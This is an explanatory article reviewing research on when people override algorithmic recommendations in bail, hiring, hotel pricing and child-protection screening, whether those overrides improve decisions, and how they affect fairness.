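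Suppose a court system considers it equally bad to detain someone who would not have committed a crime and to release someone who does. A judge who agrees will release a defendant if the probability of a crime is at most 50 percent. Now suppose that, when the algorithm has recommended detention, a wrong release is three times as bad for her as a wrong detention. She will then release the defendant only if the probability is at most 25 percent.

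The recommendation creates a disagreement interval between 25 and 50 percent. If the judge hears something in court that lowers her estimate from 60 percent to 40, she still detains the defendant, so her private information goes unused. The court system would want a release, and she would have chosen one herself without the recommendation. As the extra loss grows, she overrides the recommendation only when she is sure.

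The extra loss might come from the institution. A bad outcome can lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor who ignored a recommendation has more to explain than one who followed it. It might also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people judge outcomes against what the recommended action would have produced, then overriding it and doing worse feels like a loss, and hurts more than an equally bad mistake made by following it.

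McLaughlin and Spiess expect the extra loss to be greater when a judge releases someone against advice than when a judge detains someone against it. The release may end up in the newspapers, but the detention will seldom draw criticism, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### Changing what the algorithm recommends

If one recommendation distorts decisions, the designer can issue it less often. In McLaughlin and Spiess's running example, the judge has one clue about the defendant and the algorithm has another. Each clue is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant will commit a crime if the two add up to at least 1. The table shows how often the judge decides wrongly, with and without the extra loss from the bail example.

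| What the algorithm gives the judge | Wrong decisions, no extra loss | Wrong decisions, extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Detain" for the riskier half, "release" for the rest | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| "Detain" for the riskiest 44%, "release" for the rest | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| "Detain", "release" or "don't know", in the best proportions | 8.3% | 8.9% |

Recommending detention less often helps only slightly in this example. Adding a "don't know" message helps much more, mainly because three messages carry more information than two. It also lets the judge use her own clue in some cases without fear of contradicting a recommendation. That is why it cuts the error rate by 5 percentage points when there is an extra loss and by only about 4 when there isn't.

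McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if "don't know" carries no penalty, some version of the three-way recommendation always does at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better. Ordinary recommendations lack that guarantee, and people can do worse with one than without one if the extra loss is large and the case is hard to decide.

Many tools give people a score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor who sees a high score may still take it as an instruction to order a test. For these tools, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores near the cutoff, because these scores give little information about which action is better but still put pressure on people to choose the one the score appears to point to. Xu's weakened predictions also give up accuracy to get better decisions, but they work by changing what the person believes, whereas withholding scores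 is meant to remove the penalty for going against them.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A researcher must separate recommendations from the predictions behind them to show that recommendations have this effect in real decisions. Most agencies introduce both at once, but Kentucky's judges had access to predictions before recommendations. Within a day of each booking, a court officer called a judge, described the case, and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, based on a checklist with a maximum score of 24 points.

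In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. The recommendation was to be lenient, meaning to require no money, in 90 percent of cases, but judges had previously been lenient in only 32 percent. The state would have had to set the cutoff at a score of 4 to match what judges were already doing.

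Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which came with a recommendation, with high-risk cases before and after the law. Judges had made lenient decisions in 31 percent of the low- and moderate-risk cases before the law, and that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk cases.

She then compared defendants just below and just above the line at 14, who had almost the same predicted risk. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before the law, they were already 6.5 points more likely to get it, partly because judges heard the word "moderate" instead of "high", and partly because defendants just above the line more often had an earlier felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

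The recommendation may not explain all of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have started using the prediction when they started receiving the recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright compared leniency on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30 to 40 percent for these marginal cases.

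Albright calculated that range from point estimates, so the true uncertainty is wider. The records also cover less than three months before the law. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from the word "low" when a person was accused of a misdemeanour and had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

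### Liability and its rivals

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they already had the risk levels, so it must have done more than tell them about risk. Albright attributes this to liability. A judge looks foolish or careless if somebody they release then commits a crime, but can pass on some of the blame if the state recommended the release. She cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

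Other explanations also fit the data. Judges now had to give a reason for requiring money, which took only a few words but made not requiring it slightly easier. They may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, which had made clear that it wanted fewer people in jail. Or they may have treated it as a default and thought less about the alternatives. Leniency towards high-risk defendants hardly changed, which is evidence against a general shift in mood among judges. But this doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because they all predict a change only where there was a recommendation. In a summary on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright makes the safer claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

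The Kentucky case also gives reason to doubt that such pressure is always wasteful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge shares the principal's goals until the recommendation distorts her choice. But a judge who fears blame for every wrong release will be too strict even without a recommendation, and a recommendation to release can bring her closer to what the law intends. Whether shifting the blame helps therefore depends on whether judges were already too strict or too lenient. It also depends on where the agency sets the cutoff for recommending release, which the risk scores alone can't determine.

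### Recommendations that fit what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that when a person can override an algorithm's advice, the advice matters only if it changes what the person does. Designers should therefore ignore cases that people will decide for themselves and choose the best advice for the rest. They should do this instead of following the usual practice of building an algorithm to make the best decision it can and then presenting that decision as advice.

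Their framework describes each decision-maker by what she would do without a recommendation and whether she would follow one. It assumes that advice never pushes people in the opposite direction, so nobody rejects an applicant *because* the algorithm recommended hiring. The value of recommending "hire" for a group of applicants is then the average benefit of hiring those whom the decision-maker would reject without the recommendation but accept with it. This can be quite different from the average quality of the whole group.

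They tested this in an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants could see which job an applicant wanted. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 percent of those for sales jobs and 40 percent of those for communications jobs. The algorithm could see only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Job or personality type alone was enough to get 76 percent of decisions right. Participants also had an explanation of their algorithm and a chart showing how job and personality type together determined whether an applicant was good.

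The ordinary algorithm recommended rejecting type A and hiring everyone else, which is the best an algorithm could do alone. The complementary algorithm was the same except that it also recommended rejecting type E. Hiring type E made sense across all the jobs combined because of the engineers, but participants didn't need help with engineers. Most of the other type E applicants were bad.

| Help received | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
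|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Ordinary algorithm | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People using the ordinary algorithm did about as well as it would have done alone. People using the complementary algorithm did better than either they or the algorithm could have done alone, and they overrode it more often. Anyone who always followed the complementary algorithm would have turned away good engineers. An agency that chose between the two by how often staff agreed with them would have chosen the ordinary algorithm, even though people did better with the complementary one.

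McLaughlin and Spiess also tried versions that made no recommendation for types B and C. Combining this with the complementary approach should have given the best results, since a perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. But participants got 80.1 percent right, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the simpler complementary version. People's own decisions were erratic, and the more complicated advice may have been harder to use.

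The experiment made the designers' job easy because they knew exactly what participants could see, participants faced no blame for disagreeing, and a comprehension test had screened out about a third of those who started. A real agency rarely knows what its staff notice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on records of decisions that people made without help, so that it concentrates on the kinds of cases they got wrong. This method works only if people are more likely to take advice on the cases they handle badly, which may not be true of people who are confidently wrong. It also requires records that show which decisions were mistakes, and a child-protection agency doesn't have those for the reports it closed.

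### Getting a busy manager to act

A judge in Kentucky had to make a decision in every case, but a hotel manager can ignore a recommended price and leave the old one in place, so the designer has to get the manager's attention. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels that bought price recommendations from an outside company. Most were family businesses, and they had about 50 rooms each. Setting prices was a small part of the manager's week.

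The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35. When they did, they copied the exact recommendation 84 percent of the time, or 95 percent if it had moved by more than 10 percent. Copying it took a single click. When they typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation.

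Garcia and colleagues explain this pattern by a conflict over the manager's time. The company advertises the extra revenue it brings to hotels, so it wants prices to be right every day, but the manager is the one who has to give them attention. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. If the best price has gone up by 10 percent, recommending a 12 percent increase makes the old price look worse and may prompt the manager to act.

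In their model, managers know about the exaggeration and allow for it, much as the county discounted the caseworker's inflated reports. The company still can't stop exaggerating, because managers who expect it would read an accurate figure as a smaller change and respond even less often. A manager who is short of time copies a price she knows is a little off because working out the right one would take longer. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommendations overstate the change by a factor of 1.2 on average, and by between 1.05 and 1.5 at individual hotels.

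The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred this estimate from the managers' behaviour. Managers who were just cautious about moving away from the old price would also pass on less than the full change. The estimate therefore assumes that managers judge the algorithm correctly.

According to the same model, the existing arrangement, in which managers controlled prices, reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced them by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often, and about 10 percent from ending the exaggeration. The managers often had good information about demand but seldom found time to use it.

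McLaughlin and Spiess's remedy of withholding some recommendations would backfire here, because the old price would stay in place. Some pricing companies instead let the algorithm make any change within an agreed range and ask the manager to approve prices outside it. This would save her time and remove most of the reason to exaggerate small changes. But it relies on her to check the largest changes, which the managers in these hotels were most likely to accept unchanged.

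## Do overrides improve decisions in practice?

The value of a right to override depends on how often people use it correctly. This is hard to find out because a decision usually determines which outcomes anyone can see. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed court or committed a new crime. The court soon finds out when a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain. Hiring has the same problem, since a firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

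An analyst who ignores the missing outcomes of detained defendants will get the comparison between judges and the algorithm wrong. Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores, and 20 of them would commit misconduct if all 100 were released. Judges detain 15 of the 100, including 8 of those 20. Of the 85 they release, 12 commit misconduct, or about 14 percent. Releasing all 100 would have produced a rate of 20 percent. Using the 14 percent figure to evaluate the algorithm would make it look better than it is, because the judges detained 8 people who would have committed misconduct.

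A judge may also override an algorithm without disagreeing with any of its predictions. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores out of 100, and a cautious judge releases only the lowest 70. She has overridden ten recommendations, but only because she tolerates less risk. The defendants she releases will probably commit less misconduct than the algorithm's 80, but that isn't evidence of her skill at predicting misconduct.

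Another judge also releases 70 people but swaps ten of the cautious judge's choices for ten people with higher scores. If three of the ten she releases commit misconduct, and only one of the ten she detains in their place would have done so, her swaps lead to two more people committing misconduct. To test her predictions, an analyst has to compare her with the algorithm at the same release rate and know what the people she detained would have done if released.

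### Bail judges against their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether overrides improve decisions, using 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

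The 62 judges could override the algorithm's recommendations for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. Defendants who couldn't pay their bail count as detained.

The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts. Among defendants who arrived at similar times, it was effectively chance which judge each one got, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes:

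1. Take all defendants at or below a certain score.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group she released, and what share of those she released committed misconduct.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates what would have happened if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
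5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

Among defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, for example, the line reached 13.8 percent. The line extended only a little beyond the data, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

Without a method like this, the records would have been almost useless for comparing the judges with the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from zero, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct on release, to 98 percent, if none would have.

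| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct added by the judges' discretion | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than a random choice | 69% | 14.1 |

The extra 2.4 points are a rise of about 15 percent, or roughly 300 offences a year. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, where they also state that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 69 percent come from the working paper.

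The most striking result, that judges may have done worse than a lottery, is also the least certain. A lottery would release a cross-section of all defendants, so its misconduct rate would be an estimated 14.7 percent however many people it released. The rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9 percent. But the lottery estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the gap could easily be due to sampling error. The share of judges who did worse than the lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent.

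Releasing everyone would have increased total misconduct, even though the rate among those released would have been lower. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and about 13 in every 100 defendants, including those detained, committed misconduct. With universal release, it would have been about 15 in 100.

The differences between judges seem to be real. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges estimated to be one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

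These judges had less chance than many others to learn something useful. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who hears both lawyers argue might have more to add.

### Could the judges have had other aims?

A judge who looks bad at preventing misconduct may have had other goals. She might care much more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to keep a parent with small children out of jail. Her overrides would then reflect different values, and it would be unfair to call them mistakes.

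Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, and the results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its estimated harm to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74 percent did worse within every group the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so favouring some kinds of defendant does not explain the result.

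These tests address the worry about violence well but the worry about parents less well, because none of them separates defendants by family or job. A judge who quietly made allowances for defendants with children could still appear unskilled. She would be failing at the task the law gave her, but better predictions wouldn't change her decisions.

The reply also depends on the law being so narrow. Judges may weigh several aims at once when sentencing offenders, and a tool that predicts only reoffending can't show whether they weighed them well. The same goes for call screening. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the risk the Allegheny tool predicts is only one of the things a screener should consider, along with what the caller said and whether there has been a recent investigation.

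### A randomised trial with a different result

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the Public Safety Assessment came with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose which cases had the assessment attached, and the judge made the decision in every case.

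Randomisation offers another way to deal with the missing outcomes. The records show the judge's mistake when she releases someone who then commits misconduct, but not when she requires bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Randomisation should put the same share of well-behaved people in both halves of the trial, so if more of them are released without bail in one half, fewer of them must have faced needless bail there.

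Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. Without the assessment, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 commit misconduct and 600 behave well. With it, she releases 770, of whom 160 commit misconduct and 610 behave well. She makes ten more mistaken releases but requires needless bail ten fewer times, so her total number of mistakes is the same. An analyst can work this out without knowing the total in either half.

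In the real trial, having the assessment did not change the judge's error rate. Her decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. That increase fits Albright's finding that recommendations change judges' decisions.

Always following the tool's recommendation would have led to worse decisions than letting the judge decide. It would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. The tool decided no cases alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done, but the range was narrow enough to show that the judge did better. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

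The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers tested the recommendations as the county had set them, and these tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still produce many needless bail orders if its cutoff is too strict, so the judge's overrides may have been correcting the cutoff rather than the predictions.

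The two places also used different tools, and the Dane County figures are provisional. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 first arrests and describe the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover was a constant problem. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, although new workers spent their first weeks in paid training.

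The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. Because the test reached different offices at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare offices that had it with those that did not yet have it. The test raised the average time new workers stayed by about 25 percent and the proportion who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

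So the test contained useful information, and managers made at least some use of it. To find out whether managers did better when they went against the test, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with that pool.

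If a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each colour, hiring the yellow applicant counts as two exceptions because two greens are left over. Hiring both yellows would have counted as six exceptions, because each yellow would have been hired ahead of all three greens. Her exception rate is therefore two sixths, or 33 percent, compared with the study's average of 22 percent.

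Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers who faced similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. They don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, either, since there was no sign that exceptions raised output per hour in the firms that measured it.

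Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, not only because they knew more. This conclusion is about managers' overall records, so many individual exceptions could still have been good. Suppose two managers each hire ten people, and each makes one exception for an outstanding applicant who tested badly. The second manager also makes three exceptions for friends. Her hires will be worse on average, but a ban on exceptions would have prevented the firm from hiring two of its best workers.

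The records also count some hires as exceptions when the manager didn't choose to override the test, because the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turns down a job and the manager then hires a yellow one, it looks as if she ignored the test. This is most likely to happen with unattractive jobs, which are also the ones new workers leave soonest. Comparing managers within the same office reduces this problem but can't remove it, because one team may be a worse place to work than another.

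All of these managers had discretion. The study compares those who used it more with those who used it less, so it can't directly show what would have happened if the firms had hired strictly by the test.

In a field experiment reported in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides of a retailer's decision software reduced profitability by about 6 percent. But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a growing product has a short or misleading sales history, so the merchant is more likely to know something that isn't yet in the data. The software already has most of the relevant information about a product that has sold steadily for years.

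### Catching a faulty score

The strongest evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners partly corrected for a software fault that displayed wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated about the same share of the most important calls, those that should have carried the "mandatory" label, whatever score the screen showed. This was true even when the displayed score for the risk of removal from the home was more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale.

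If the county had fully automated the decision, many of those calls would not have been investigated. The fault lasted for months, and it would have determined the decision in every case it affected.

Staff with the tool also seem to have done better than staff without it. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after they had the tool, but chose different ones. Among the calls that would have received the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The share of investigations that ended with no services and no link to an existing case fell from 63 to 56 percent.

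That last figure is encouraging, but it covers only the calls that staff chose to investigate. An investigator's decision to offer services is also a judgement about the family, so it doesn't prove that the screener was right.

The study also does not show that screeners could forecast better than a working model. They could still look up the entries that the fault had turned into zeros, and they succeeded at noticing when a family had a long history but the score implied it had none. That is much easier than predicting which of two families with the same history will harm a child. The bail judges mostly failed at a task closer to this kind of prediction.

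People may also be better at catching some errors than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too low.

It isn't clear whether explaining a score helps people catch more errors. The Allegheny tool showed staff a score with no explanation. If it had listed the facts behind the score, a screener might have spotted the false zeros at once. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that she might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records, in which case she would have missed more errors.

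### People and algorithms together

A broader way to judge overrides is by whether a person with an algorithm does better than either would alone, and usually the pair has not. In a 2021 review, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for the person, the algorithm, and the two together. The two together did best in only 16.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a larger 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and reached a similar conclusion. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to make results worse when the AI alone was better.

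The last result fits the earlier calculations, in which the same reviewer improved a poor algorithm's decisions but made a good one's worse. It also means that the average in such a review depends on which algorithms researchers happened to test. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems are much more capable at many tasks. If people have not improved as fast, their overrides will now do harm in more decisions, though this has to be checked for each task.

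The benchmark is also demanding, because an agency that doesn't know whether its staff or its algorithm makes better decisions can't simply choose the better one. A combination of the two that does slightly worse than the better one may still be a sensible choice if it avoids the worst mistakes of the other, as it did in Allegheny.

Medicine has examples of overrides that seem to help and overrides that don't, although the best known concern written guidelines rather than AI. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification in how patients responded, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other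 patients do. Doctors have strong reasons to get their own family's treatment right, so this may suggest that experts know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The bail study offers the most detailed evidence on this because it compares judges doing the same job with the same algorithm. The better judges overrode it about as often as the others, and in cases with similar scores. They were no more experienced and did not differ clearly in sex, race, politics or legal training. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, though with only 62 judges this estimate is rough.

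An agency therefore can't identify its best decision-makers by counting overrides. In the hiring study, managers who made many exceptions did worse, but only on average, and among the judges the number of overrides didn't indicate how well they decided.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model to imitate each group, using only the facts the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they used helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits mechanically to the algorithm's facts and ignoring everything else.

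| | Misconduct compared with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Weaker judges, imitated by a model | 0.7 points higher |
| Weaker judges, actual decisions | 3.5 points higher |
| Better judges, imitated by a model | Slightly higher |
| Better judges, actual decisions | 1.5 points lower |

The weaker judges had private information, but the risk reports that judges read before each decision suggest that they gave weight to the wrong parts of it. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom a court officer had noted a specific concern, although both facts did predict misconduct.

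The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they handled the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' largest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the case.

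Doctors can react the same way. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Singh, who found that after complications in a vaginal or caesarean delivery, obstetricians were more likely to switch to the other type for their next patient, and that outcomes were worse as a result.

When 28 of the judges answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. Consistent with this, they relied less on cash bail and more often required supervision or addiction treatment. The weaker judges did especially badly when they set cash bail, perhaps because they misjudged who could pay and so detained defendants they meant to release.

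The treatment orders make the better judges' success harder to interpret. If treatment itself reduces misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from having a better option than release or detention, rather than from identifying who was dangerous. That would still be a good use of discretion, but it would be a reason to let judges choose the conditions of release rather than overrule the prediction.

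More public pressure does not seem to make overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little while the judges were overriding less often.

In all of these settings, overrides worked best when the person had a specific fact that the algorithm lacked and that predicted the outcome. The screeners had the correct family history, and merchants may have known why a new product was selling. Overrides did harm when people reweighed facts the algorithm had already used, or gave weight to details that were vivid but not predictive. Meehl's example of a fact that justifies an override was a broken leg, and most of the bail judges could not reliably tell such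 facts from ones that only seemed to justify it.

It would be hard to limit the right to override to judges whose overrides improve decisions, because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them with confidence, even after more than three years of cases. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about which of the people they released went on to commit misconduct, and teaching them which facts to consider. They also suggest adding the facts that the best judges use to the algorithm. If that works, the algorithm will improve, and even the best judges will have fewer good reasons to overrule it.

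## What happens to fairness when people can override?

An agency can test an algorithm for fairness before anyone uses it, but defendants and job applicants receive the final decision, which may differ from the algorithm's recommendation. If people override recommendations more often for one group than for another, fair recommendations can lead to unfair decisions. Overrides can also make decisions fairer. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the 10 percent of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

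People use several standards of fairness. Outcome parity requires groups to receive the favourable decision at similar rates. Error-rate parity requires a given kind of wrong decision, such as needless detention, to affect groups at similar rates.

These two standards can conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants in one group would commit misconduct if released, and 40 of every 100 in another. A judge with perfect foresight would release 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. She would make no errors in either group, but the release rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To release 70 from each group, she would have to detain ten people from the first who would have behaved well and release ten from the second who would commit misconduct.

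The conflict remains when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose in both groups she releases a share *q* of the people who would behave well and a share *m* of those who would not. The groups' release rates differ by 0.2 × (*q* − *m*). They are equal only if *q* equals *m*, which means her decisions are unrelated to how people would behave.

Recorded rates of misconduct may also differ because the police watch one group more closely. An agency therefore can't use statistics alone to decide which standard it should adopt.

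### How overrides change acceptance rates

Let *A* be the share of a group that the algorithm recommends accepting. People reverse a share *r* of those recommendations and a share *s* of the recommended rejections. The group's final acceptance rate is

*A*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *A*)*s*.

In this example, the recommendations meet outcome parity exactly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for acceptance (*A*) | 50% | 50% |
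| Recommended acceptances that people reverse (*r*) | 5% | 10% |
| Recommended rejections that people reverse (*s*) | 10% | 4% |
| Final acceptance rate | 52.5% | 47% |

The final rates are 5.5 points apart, even though people overrode only 7.5 percent of the recommendations in one group and 7 percent in the other. An agency that checked only the algorithm or only the total number of overrides would miss the problem, because the gap depends on the direction of the overrides.

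The gap doesn't show why managers treated the groups differently. If each group had 1,000 applicants, managers turned down 25 recommended applicants from the first group and 50 from the second. They may have learned at interview that twice as many in the second group lacked a required licence, or they may have been prejudiced. The firm can't check how the rejected applicants would have performed.

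To check whether managers' overrides are fair, an employer can compare how well people from different groups perform after being hired against the algorithm's advice, but the averages can mislead. Suppose a manager hires anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of doing well. The two people she hires against the algorithm's advice from one group have chances of 55 and 60 percent, and the two from another group have chances of 55 and 95 percent. The second pair has a much higher average, so she seems to have demanded more of that group, even though she applied the same standard to both. Only a comparison of borderline hires would show a double standard, and the records seldom show who was borderline.

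A shrinking gap is just as hard to interpret, because people can make outcomes more equal without knowing anything about the cases. Suppose the algorithm recommends accepting 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and people reverse one recommendation in ten at random. The final rates are 58 and 42 percent, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. If the share of acceptances reversed and the share of rejections reversed are each the same for both groups, overrides multiply the gap by 1 minus the sum of the two shares.

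### Hiding a protected trait from the algorithm

Designers often try to make an algorithm fairer by withholding traits such as sex or race from it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can backfire when the algorithm advises a person who has mistaken beliefs about people with those traits.

Suppose a recruiter has to estimate applicants' scores on a maths test. Men average 56 and women 54, but she believes that men average 60 and women 50. An algorithm that ignores sex predicts 55 for everyone. That is the overall average she already expected, so she still estimates 60 for men and 50 for women. If the algorithm had predicted 58, she would have raised both estimates by the same amount, so she would learn nothing about the difference between men and women from either prediction.

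An algorithm that uses sex predicts 56 for men and 54 for women, which contradicts her belief directly. She takes a weighted average of the prediction and her own estimate. In the simplest version of the model, the weight on the prediction is

*m*τ² ÷ (σ² + *m*τ²),

where *m* is the number of past test-takers of each sex in the data, σ² is the variance of scores within each sex, and τ² measures how unsure she is of her own beliefs. With 12 past test-takers of each sex, σ = 10 and τ = 5, the weight is three quarters. Her estimates become 57 for men and 53 for women.

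| What the algorithm uses | Gap if the firm uses its predictions directly | Gap if the recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 10 |
| Everything except sex | 0 | 10 |
| Everything including sex | 2 | 4 |

If the firm used the predictions directly, leaving sex out of them would remove the gap between men and women. When the recruiter decides, leaving it out widens the gap from 4 points to 10. It also makes her estimates less accurate, so that they miss each group's true average by 4 points instead of 1. Including sex therefore improves both accuracy and equal treatment here, although there is usually a trade-off between them.

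Gillis and colleagues prove that with enough data on both groups, this reversal is very likely whenever the person overestimates a gap between them or imagines one. The exception is a person so dogmatic that no evidence would change her mind.

The result holds only if her bias comes from a mistaken belief. A recruiter who simply prefers men would not change her decisions after learning that women score nearly as well. If she had underestimated a real gap, accurate figures would widen the gap in her estimates. And if past scores reflect discrimination, separate averages for men and women will carry that discrimination into her estimates.

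Similar reversals occur in hiring even when no algorithm is involved. Gillis and colleagues cite research by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Racial discrimination in callbacks increased after employers removed the question, probably because some of them used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

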